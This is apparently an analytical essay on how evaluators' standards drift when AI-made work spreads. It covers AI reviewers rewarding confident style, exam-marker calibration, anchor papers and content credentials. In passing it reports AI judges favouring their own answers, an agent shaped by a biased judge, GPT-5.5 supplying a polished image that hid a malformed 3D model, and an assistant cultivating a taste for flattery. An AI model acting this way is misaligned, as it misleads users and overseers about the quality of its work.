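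Clear, confident writing used to take effort and skill, so a busy reviewer could reasonably treat it as a sign of careful work. AI weakens that sign. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half of all papers are good, and that 80% of the good ones and 20% of the weak ones are well written. A well-written paper then has an 80% chance of being good. Now suppose that everyone gets an AI editor, and 95% of good papers and 90% of weak ones are well written. The chance falls to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%.

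Polish has become weaker evidence that a paper is good, so a careful reviewer should give it less weight. The problem here is a reviewer who keeps trusting polish as much as before, whereas in most of the earlier cases the danger was that a standard would change. Bad writing has also become weaker evidence that a paper is bad. In the example, the chance that a badly written paper is good rises from 20% to 33%.

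The ICLR scores don't clearly show whether reviewers have adjusted. The more AI text a paper contained, the lower its average score, so polish wasn't enough to earn these papers high scores. But Emi thinks they may have been worse research. If so, reviewers could have kept rewarding good prose while marking the papers down for other faults.

AI reviewers do not seem to have learned to discount style. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used language models to rewrite research papers in more confident and less confident styles. The AI reviewers favoured the confident versions regardless of the scientific content. This design suits the question much better than Emi's because it compares versions of the same paper. Repeating it every year with human reviewers would show whether they are learning to discount style.

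Other signs of quality have the same weakness. Emi notes that a long review once suggested a thoughtful reviewer, but that AI reviews are longer and often say less. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes a design project for which GPT-5.5 supplied a handsome picture of a bathroom. GPT-5.5 had made the picture with an image generator, so a client who looked only at the picture would not have known that the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed.

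Evaluators can respond by checking something harder to fake. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference, without further review. An invented reference is solid evidence of carelessness, however well the paper reads, though having real references doesn't make a paper good.

### Models that judge their own work

Developers increasingly use language models to grade other models because people are slow and expensive. A model acting as a grader may favour its own answers, which researchers call self-preference. Self-preference is hard to measure because when a strong model ranks its own answer first, that answer may actually be the best.

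*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank a panel of other models gives the same answer. If the model ranks it second and the panel's average is fourth, the model has favoured itself by two places. All eight judges favoured their own answers, and they favoured answers from their own model family by about the same amount.

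Hiding the names made hardly any difference. When the researchers told the judges who had written each answer, the bias fell by about 8%. The judges must therefore have been responding mostly to the text. They may have recognised it as their own. In earlier experiments, reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, GPT-4 was considerably better than two weaker models at picking out its own summaries. A judge might also favour familiar text without recognising it, because the same training shaped both how it writes and what it rates highly.

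*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models as judges and found that eight favoured their own answers, nine marked them down and three showed no clear bias either way. The bias ranged from 0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This study and the medical study used different tasks and measures and, according to the medical study, the choice of measure matters. Anyone who relies on a particular judge would have to test it for this bias.

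The evidence that judges favour related models is also weaker than it first appears. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) examined models that handle images as well as text, including four built on the Qwen family. The judge favoured its relative in nine of the twelve pairings among those four, but if each pairing were a coin toss, nine or more would come out that way about 7% of the time.

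Favouring related models is a particular concern because developers often have one model write the examples another learns from, and may then use the first model to grade the second. The second model has learned to write like its judge, so it can score well without being better. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) lists this problem, called preference leakage, among the structural problems of AI grading. The results on model families are consistent with leakage but can't isolate it, because related models share much more than a few training examples. Researchers could isolate it by training two copies of the same model on examples written by two different models, then having each of those models judge both copies.

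Self-preference matters most where a person would have chosen differently. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its work and judges the results by the standard it applies to its employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met that standard. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe an earlier round in which Claude Fable 5.1 made a chart that was too crowded to read easily, although it had seen many examples of Epoch's style. Epoch's designer made a simple one. A judge with a strong enough self-preference could still pick the crowded chart if it had made it.

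A model that chose AI work over better human work might favour machine-made work in general, rather than only its own, which would be self-preference in the strict sense. Either way, if a company let the model choose between human and AI drafts, the AI drafts would win too often and then serve as examples of good work.

### An agent that adapts to its judge

A biased judge can also shape the system it is judging. *EPC* (2026) sets out a standard procedure for measuring this. An AI agent chooses among eleven ways of approaching a task, each with its own weight. In every round, a judge compares the agent's answer with one from a fixed baseline approach. A win adds 0.08 to the weight of the approach used, a loss subtracts 0.04, and the program rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. After thirty rounds on one kind of task, the agent goes on to another kind. The procedure then measures

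*γ* = ‖**w**<sub>A→B</sub> − **w**<sub>B</sub>‖ / ‖**w**<sub>B</sub>‖

where **w**<sub>B</sub> is the set of weights after training on the second kind of task alone, and **w**<sub>A→B</sub> is the set after training on both in turn. A *γ* of 0 means that the earlier training left no trace.

*γ* averaged 1.18 over eight runs with GPT-4o as the judge, and 0.03 over thirty runs with DeepSeek's model judging its own answers. The second figure isn't evidence that models judge themselves fairly, because both answers in each comparison came from the same model. *EPC* also warns that a judge may produce a low value because it can't tell good answers from bad.

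The high values are hard to interpret as well. If a judge tossed a coin, an approach would still gain 0.02 on average each time the agent used it, before rescaling. Approaches that the agent happened to try early could therefore dominate even under a judge with no preferences. *EPC* acknowledges that the unequal steps may inflate *γ*. A version with equal steps gave 0 in all eight runs with GPT-4o, but the model may have changed in the meantime. In any case, *γ* describes what happens to the agent, so it can't show that a judge's standard has changed.

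### Readers who reject machine style

Some readers have learned what machine writing looks like. Emi tells authors to watch for reviews with short bold headings, superficial complaints and long passages with little content. Bestvater and colleagues point to em dashes, lists of three and the "it's not just X, it's Y" construction. Lists like these help readers tell AI text from human writing, much as Goodman expected that labelling Van Meegeren's forgeries would help viewers tell them from real Vermeers.

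If readers reject text they recognise as machine-written, machine style could become a handicap, and their standard would move away from it. The low scores for AI-heavy papers at ICLR fit this, though weak research would explain them equally well. But the heavy AI users in Abdulhai and colleagues' essay experiment noticed that the writing didn't sound like them and were satisfied anyway.

The best-known signs of AI writing may already be going out of date on these web pages. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the share of AI-written .com pages rose from 6.6% to 9.4%. Yet words such as "delve" became about 8% less common on recent pages, and "it's not just X, it's Y" about 13% less common, while em dashes continued to increase. Perhaps developers and users have started to remove the phrases that give AI away. But the changes are small and could come from differences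 in which pages carried a date.

Rejecting machine style also means rejecting some human writing, because models learned these habits from people. Journalists and academics used em dashes long before chatbots did. Suppose a feature appears in 60% of AI-written pages and 20% of human ones. On the web as a whole, where about 10% of pages are AI-written, a page with that feature has only a 25% chance of being AI-written, so a reader who rejected all such pages would be wrong about three in four. The chance is 62% among recent pages, where the AI-written share is 35%, and 3% on a government site, where the share is about 1%.

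## Ways to keep a standard fixed, and what each costs

A reader who rejects every page that sounds machine-written is trying to defend a standard by personal judgment. Exam boards use more systematic methods, because a candidate's mark shouldn't depend on who reads the essay or in which year.

### Keeping exam markers in step

Markers learn a written guide and then study anchor papers, which are real answers that show what each mark looks like. Anchor papers serve the same purpose as the frozen models on Chatbot Arena and the repeated idea in the Duke study. The federal agency NCES runs NAEP, a national test of American school pupils. For each new question, scoring staff supply 200 sample answers, and specialists choose from these the anchor papers, the practice sets and the qualifying sets used to test new markers.

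*The critical role of anchor paper selection in writing assessment* found that groups using different anchor papers gave different scores and even ranked the essays differently. It attributes this to the anchor papers, since neither group seemed harsher in general. Anchor papers can hold all the markers to one standard, but that standard depends on which papers the committee picks.

During marking, many testing companies include scripts that experts have already scored, without telling the markers which ones they are. If a marker's scores differ too much from the experts', the company may retrain or dismiss the marker, or have someone else rescore their work, as the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* explains.

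*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) analysed 644,670 of these hidden checks on 1,329 markers of an American English test. The markers gave short answers 0, 1 or 2 points, and 5% of the answers they scored were checks. Their scores differed from the experts' by 0.15 points on average, so if hardly any were two points out, about 85% matched exactly. Average accuracy didn't change noticeably over the weeks of marking, although individual markers' accuracy varied from day to day.

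However, the study measured only the size of each error, so a marker who went from slightly too generous to equally too harsh would have appeared unchanged. The study also left out full essays. A summary of other research, Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, reports that essay markers became slightly harsher on some traits over successive tests and moderately more lenient on others. The net effect was less than one point on scales of 432 to 582 points. The opposite drifts may have partly cancelled out, so a stable total doesn't prove that the standard for each criterion stayed fixed.

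A check is also less reliable if the person doing it can see the mark they are checking. *Rater Accuracy and Training Group Effects in Expert- and Supervisor-Based Monitoring Systems* (Baird, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) compares two methods that an English exam board used side by side in 2003. In one, each marker scored five photocopied scripts without seeing the chief examiner's marks. In the other, a supervisor re-marked five scripts from the marker's own pile with the marker's scores in view. On papers that called for a single overall judgment, the median gap between marker and chief examiner was 2.7% of the maximum score, while the gap between marker and supervisor was 2.0%, probably because the first mark influenced the supervisors. The markers chose which of their own scripts to submit, which could also have narrowed the gap, but Baird and colleagues think they were too rushed to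 pick flattering ones.

The markers had trained in teams of about five. On the photocopied scripts, differences between teams accounted for 16% of the unexplained variation in accuracy, compared with 6% for differences between markers in the same team. Each team seems to have formed its own standard during training. The supervisors' re-marking understated these differences, and a supervisor who shares a team's standard is unlikely to notice that it is wrong.

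### Re-marking old scripts

Exam boards compare one year with another by having this year's markers re-mark a sample of old scripts. NAEP also uses answers from earlier years to decide which new markers qualify. In *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) show that the obvious analysis, comparing the average old mark with the average new one, can indicate drift where there is none. In their deliberately extreme example, every mark is a 1 or a 2, and the new markers give half the scripts a 1 and half a 2, regardless of the old marks.

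| Old marks in the sample | Old average | New average | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty 1s and fifty 2s | 1.5 | 1.5 | None |
| Ten 1s and ninety 2s | 1.9 | 1.5 | Harsher by 0.4 |
| Eighty 1s and twenty 2s | 1.2 | 1.5 | More lenient by 0.3 |

The new markers behave the same way in all three cases. Marks contain some error, so a script with a high first mark tends to get a lower second one, even from a colleague on the same day. Donoghue and Sgammato allow for this by taking the scripts that first got, say, a 2, and comparing the marks a second marker gave such scripts at the time with the marks they get now. In simulations, their method detected drift well and seldom raised a false alarm. An AI developer could make the same mistake as the exam board by asking people to re-rate only its highest-scoring answers. The scores would probably fall, and the raters would seem to have become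 stricter.

### Estimating each marker's severity

Statistical models can also estimate how harsh each marker is from ordinary marking. The most widely used is the many-facet Rasch model. For a question that markers either pass or fail, it gives the chance of a pass as

1/(1 + e<sup>−1.7(*θ* − *β*)</sup>)

where *θ* is the candidate's ability and *β* is the marker's severity. A candidate with a *θ* of 0.5 has a 70% chance of passing with a marker whose *β* is 0. If the marker's *β* rises to 0.5, the chance falls to 50%.

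Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, lets a marker's severity, *β*, change over time but assumes that it usually stays close to its value in the previous period. This assumption should help most when a marker has read only a few scripts in a day, since a handful of low marks could easily be due to chance. The model also estimates how much each marker tends to drift.

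These models need something to link the markers, such as scripts they have in common. If each script gets one mark and the marks fall, the markers may have become harsher or the scripts worse. For an American exam in English literature, Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition*, circulated the same benchmark essays during live marking. A panel had agreed on the scores for these essays beforehand, so the researchers could compare markers who otherwise had no scripts in common.

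Agreement among markers doesn't guarantee that their standard stays fixed. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, found that essay markers drifted towards the average while their supervisors were receiving feedback on them, though a planned test of the feedback's effect didn't succeed. Markers who converge treat that day's candidates more equally, but the average could be moving, and comparing the markers with one another wouldn't reveal it.

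### When the anchors age

Anchor papers go out of date as pupils write about new things or approach a question in ways that none of the papers illustrates. Markers then have to decide for themselves how the guide applies, and NAEP adds notes to its training materials recording how they handled the new kind of answer. After enough years, these notes could amount to a new standard that nobody adopted as a whole, but each step is at least recorded in writing.

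Sometimes notes aren't enough, and Donoghue and Sgammato say a board may then have to treat the same question as a different one in each year, or in extreme cases leave it out of the later results. Either way, the question no longer links the years. Anchors can also become less reliable with use. A marker who recognises a hidden check may recall the right score or take unusual care over it, so the result will be a poor measure of how they mark everything else.

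### Subtracting the drift

Without an anchor, judges can become more generous and the higher scores can be mistaken for better work. Chen and colleagues cite an online labour market where average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching rise in quality.

Some invented numbers show how an anchor corrects for this. A panel scores a chatbot's answers out of 10 in spring and a new version's answers in autumn, and the new answers score 0.6 points higher. But the panel also rates one saved answer, the anchor, both times, and the anchor's score rises by 0.4 points although the answer hasn't changed. The estimated improvement is therefore 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points.

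The subtraction assumes that the panel became more generous by the same amount towards both. What it actually gives is

real improvement + (drift on the new answers − drift on the anchor)

The same panel scores could come from better answers or worse ones. If the saved answer gained 0.4 only because the panel had seen it before, the new answers got no such bonus, and their whole 0.6 gain is real. But if the panel had grown fond of the chatbot's style and become 0.7 points more generous towards it, while the saved answer was written in a plainer style, the new answers would really be 0.1 points worse.

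Zhang and colleagues used a repeated research idea to make this kind of correction and found limited support for the assumption. Participants who rated the repeated idea highly changed their scores about as much, on average, as those who rated it low. But the idea always came from a human-written paper, so this doesn't show that ratings of AI-written ideas drifted by the same amount.

Subtracting also adds uncertainty. If the margin of error is 0.2 points for the new answers and 0.4 for the single anchor, and the two errors are independent, the margin for the difference is √(0.2² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.45. That is more than twice the 0.2 points that remained after subtracting. More anchors would reduce the margin and could also cover a wider range of styles. A single anchor is best for detecting a general change in leniency. If the panel has started to prefer long answers, the score of a medium-length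 anchor may not change.

### Labelled fakes and tests of origin

Other methods protect the reference set from contamination. Museums can keep exposed fakes on view, which gives people Goodman's two labelled classes to compare. This helps people recognise more work by a known forger, but not work by a forger with different habits. For machine-written text, the labelled examples go out of date as the models change. Hanging a doubtful picture among genuine ones, as the staff at Cassirer's gallery did, removes the need to rely on memory, but someone still has to know which pictures are genuine.

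A test that doesn't depend on appearance can supply that knowledge, as tests of the lead in *Emmaus* and the fluorine in the Piltdown bones did. Documents can supply it too, unless the forger has tampered with them. Irvin mentions a forger's accomplice who bound false pages into old exhibition catalogues in a prominent art library, so a researcher who distrusted the painting and looked up its history would have found the false history confirmed.

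Even a perfect test of a work's origin protects only the reference set, so the judges' standards can still change. Chatbot Arena's voters became harsher although they were judging real answers from models that hadn't changed.

Content credentials are an attempt to test the origin of digital pictures, video and sound. A camera or editing program attaches a record of the device or software that made the file and any later edits. It also calculates a short digital fingerprint of the contents and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and if someone has altered the file without updating the record, the fingerprint won't match. C2PA, a coalition of technology and media companies, publishes the main technical standard.

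At present, a missing credential is only weak evidence that a picture is fake. Many genuine files never had one, a screenshot doesn't carry it over, and a website may discard it when compressing an upload. Suppose that half the pictures in a collection are fake, and that 10% of the genuine ones and none of the fakes have valid credentials. A picture without credentials then has a 53% chance of being fake, barely more than the 50% before checking. A curator who kept only the pictures with credentials would have a clean reference set but would lose nine out of ten genuine pictures. Publication rules for antiquities have the same drawback.

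A valid credential can also mislead. If someone photographs a fake on a screen, the result is a genuine photograph with a genuine signature. Credentials also do little for ordinary text, because anyone can copy the words without the record.

### Archives from before the chatbots

For text, an early date is often the best evidence of human authorship. Web archives hold copies of pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and they record the date of each copy themselves, so it doesn't depend on what the page's author claims. Bestvater and colleagues used such pages to check their detector. Teachers could also use old texts as anchors, for example by mixing essays from 2021 with this year's and checking whether the old ones still get the same marks.

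An archive of this kind contains almost no chatbot text, though it does contain earlier spam and machine translation. It also becomes dated, as anchor papers do. Since 2022 people have taken up new subjects and expressions for reasons unrelated to AI, and a judge who relied on the archive might count these against a new text. Old texts can help show that writing or marking has changed, but they are much weaker evidence that AI caused the change, because they can't show how people would be writing now if chatbots had never appeared.

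### Checking outcomes and isolating judges

Sometimes people can check whether work succeeds, for example by running a program or reading a cited page to see if it supports a claim. Outcomes can show that approved work is no longer good, even if every judge's standard has moved in the same direction. But they are often slow and expensive to obtain. Zhang and colleagues say that carrying out every research idea is infeasible, so studies of AI-generated ideas use ratings instead.

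Outcomes are also usually known only for accepted work. A funder who accepts 20 proposals out of 100 learns how those 20 turned out but nothing about the other 80. If the funder has started to turn down good proposals of an unfamiliar kind, the accepted ones may still succeed as often as before. The funder could find out by backing a few rejected proposals at random, but would have to spend money on work that the judges considered bad. Some judgments, such as who painted a picture, have no later outcome to check them against.

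A company can also limit what its judges see. It can write its criteria before anyone reads the outputs, or keep a panel of judges who don't use chatbots. Hiding earlier verdicts is the easiest precaution, and the English supervisors' results suggest it is worthwhile. Fixing the criteria early is harder because nobody foresees every fault, as the developers in Shankar and colleagues' study found.

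People are also hard to isolate from AI writing because it is so common. Newcomers to Chatbot Arena were already stricter when they cast their first recorded vote, so keeping them off the site earlier wouldn't have preserved their old standard. A panel that avoided all AI text might keep its standard, but it would gradually become less familiar with the work it was supposed to judge.

### Should the standard stay where it was?

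The main objection to all these methods is that the original standard may have been wrong. If the art world had never revised de la Faille's 1928 catalogue, the catalogue would still list 33 suspect Van Goghs. Good work also changes standards, as it should. In an essay that Irvin quotes, the poet T. S. Eliot wrote that when a really new work of art appears, "the whole existing order must be, if ever so slightly, altered".

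Irvin gives an example from the critic Leo Steinberg, who was dismayed by what Jasper Johns's paintings seemed to do to all other art. The modern painters Willem de Kooning and Franz Kline suddenly seemed to belong with Rembrandt and Giotto, because next to Johns they were all "painters of illusion". Their pictures hadn't changed, so by the usual test this was evaluator drift. But Steinberg may have noticed something the older comparisons had hidden.

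*Emmaus* also altered the existing order, including the place of the genuine *Christ in the House of Martha and Mary*. Eliot was writing about work that is really new, but we can't tell whether a work is really new by how much it changes the order.

Irvin adds that a new standard in art can become partly true because critics adopt it. When critics praise a feature, other artists may develop it, and the first work then becomes the start of something important. Belief can't make an attribution true in this way. Vermeer didn't paint the religious pictures that Van Meegeren sold, however many scholars believed that such lost works existed.

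How firmly to hold a standard therefore depends on its purpose. An attribution should change only with new evidence about who made the work, or a better reading of the old evidence. Exam marks have to mean the same thing from one year to the next, so a board has good reason to keep even an imperfect standard until it can replace it openly, preferably after marking one set of scripts under both the old and new standards. Chatbot users have no duty to be consistent and may reasonably want more than they did last year. Anchors are useful in all three cases because they let people measure a change without having to reverse it.

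### Improvement or capture?

When an anchor shows that the judges' standard has changed, someone has to decide whether the judges have learned something or have just got used to work made to please them. One test is whether they would still endorse the change if they knew what had caused it. A shopper who got used to adulterated olive oil can at least decide not to trust that taste. An art historian who found that a belief about Vermeer rested on a forgery would normally give it up.

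This test fails when people use the changed standard to judge the change. The writer in the earlier flattery example can learn exactly how the assistant created a taste for praise and still be glad of it, because praise is better than candour by the new standard.

Irvin's provisional trust suggests a slower test for art, in which viewers wait to see whether a puzzling feature comes to seem good on its own and whether later works develop it. But familiarity alone can make a feature seem good, and a forger can supply the later works. Van Meegeren painted more religious "Vermeers" within a few years of *Emmaus*, so anyone who had taken it as a sign that more would turn up seemed to be right.

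Independently checked cases avoid this problem. If judges give more correct verdicts after their standard changes, and the correct answers come from neither the judges nor the people whose work they judge, the judges have probably learned something. But the checked cases may leave out the difficult ones. Suppose an expert becomes suspicious of anything unusual and is tested on 30 exposed forgeries and 30 undisputed Vermeers. The expert's score might rise from 48 to 56 out of 60. The expert would now reject an unusual but genuine Vermeer, but the test wouldn't show this, because such a painting is likely to be in dispute and so left out. The small painting of a woman at a virginal, which experts doubted more after the Van Meegeren affair, may be such a painting. Checked cases also can't settle whether Steinberg was right about Johns.

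It may also help to ask whether the judges changed their minds for a reason or through mere exposure. De la Faille had a good reason for his first reversal, the letter from Van Gogh's nephew. The people who worked with Glickman and Sharot's biased program had no such reason to see more faces as sad.

But exposure can also teach people something true. Many people can tell a pair of twins apart without being able to say which features they use. People who trusted only those changes in their standards that came with reasons would have to dismiss this kind of skill. Reasons can also mislead people, as they did in Batista and Griffiths' number game.

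People may not know their own reasons, either. Zhang and colleagues note that the criteria people report often differ from the rules they follow. They found that a score based on each participant's stated priorities predicted the overall rating well. But they calculated that score from the same person's ratings for originality, clarity and so on, so it would probably have tracked the overall rating under almost any set of priorities.

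Cases that can be checked against facts deserve the most weight, because the other two tests depend largely on what judges believe about themselves. When there is no fact to check, it may help to bring in someone who hasn't been through the change. A friend who has never used the flattering assistant could read the writer's latest draft and hear why it deserves the praise. Convincing the friend would be some evidence that the writer has learned something, though a good enough writer might do so without having learned anything.
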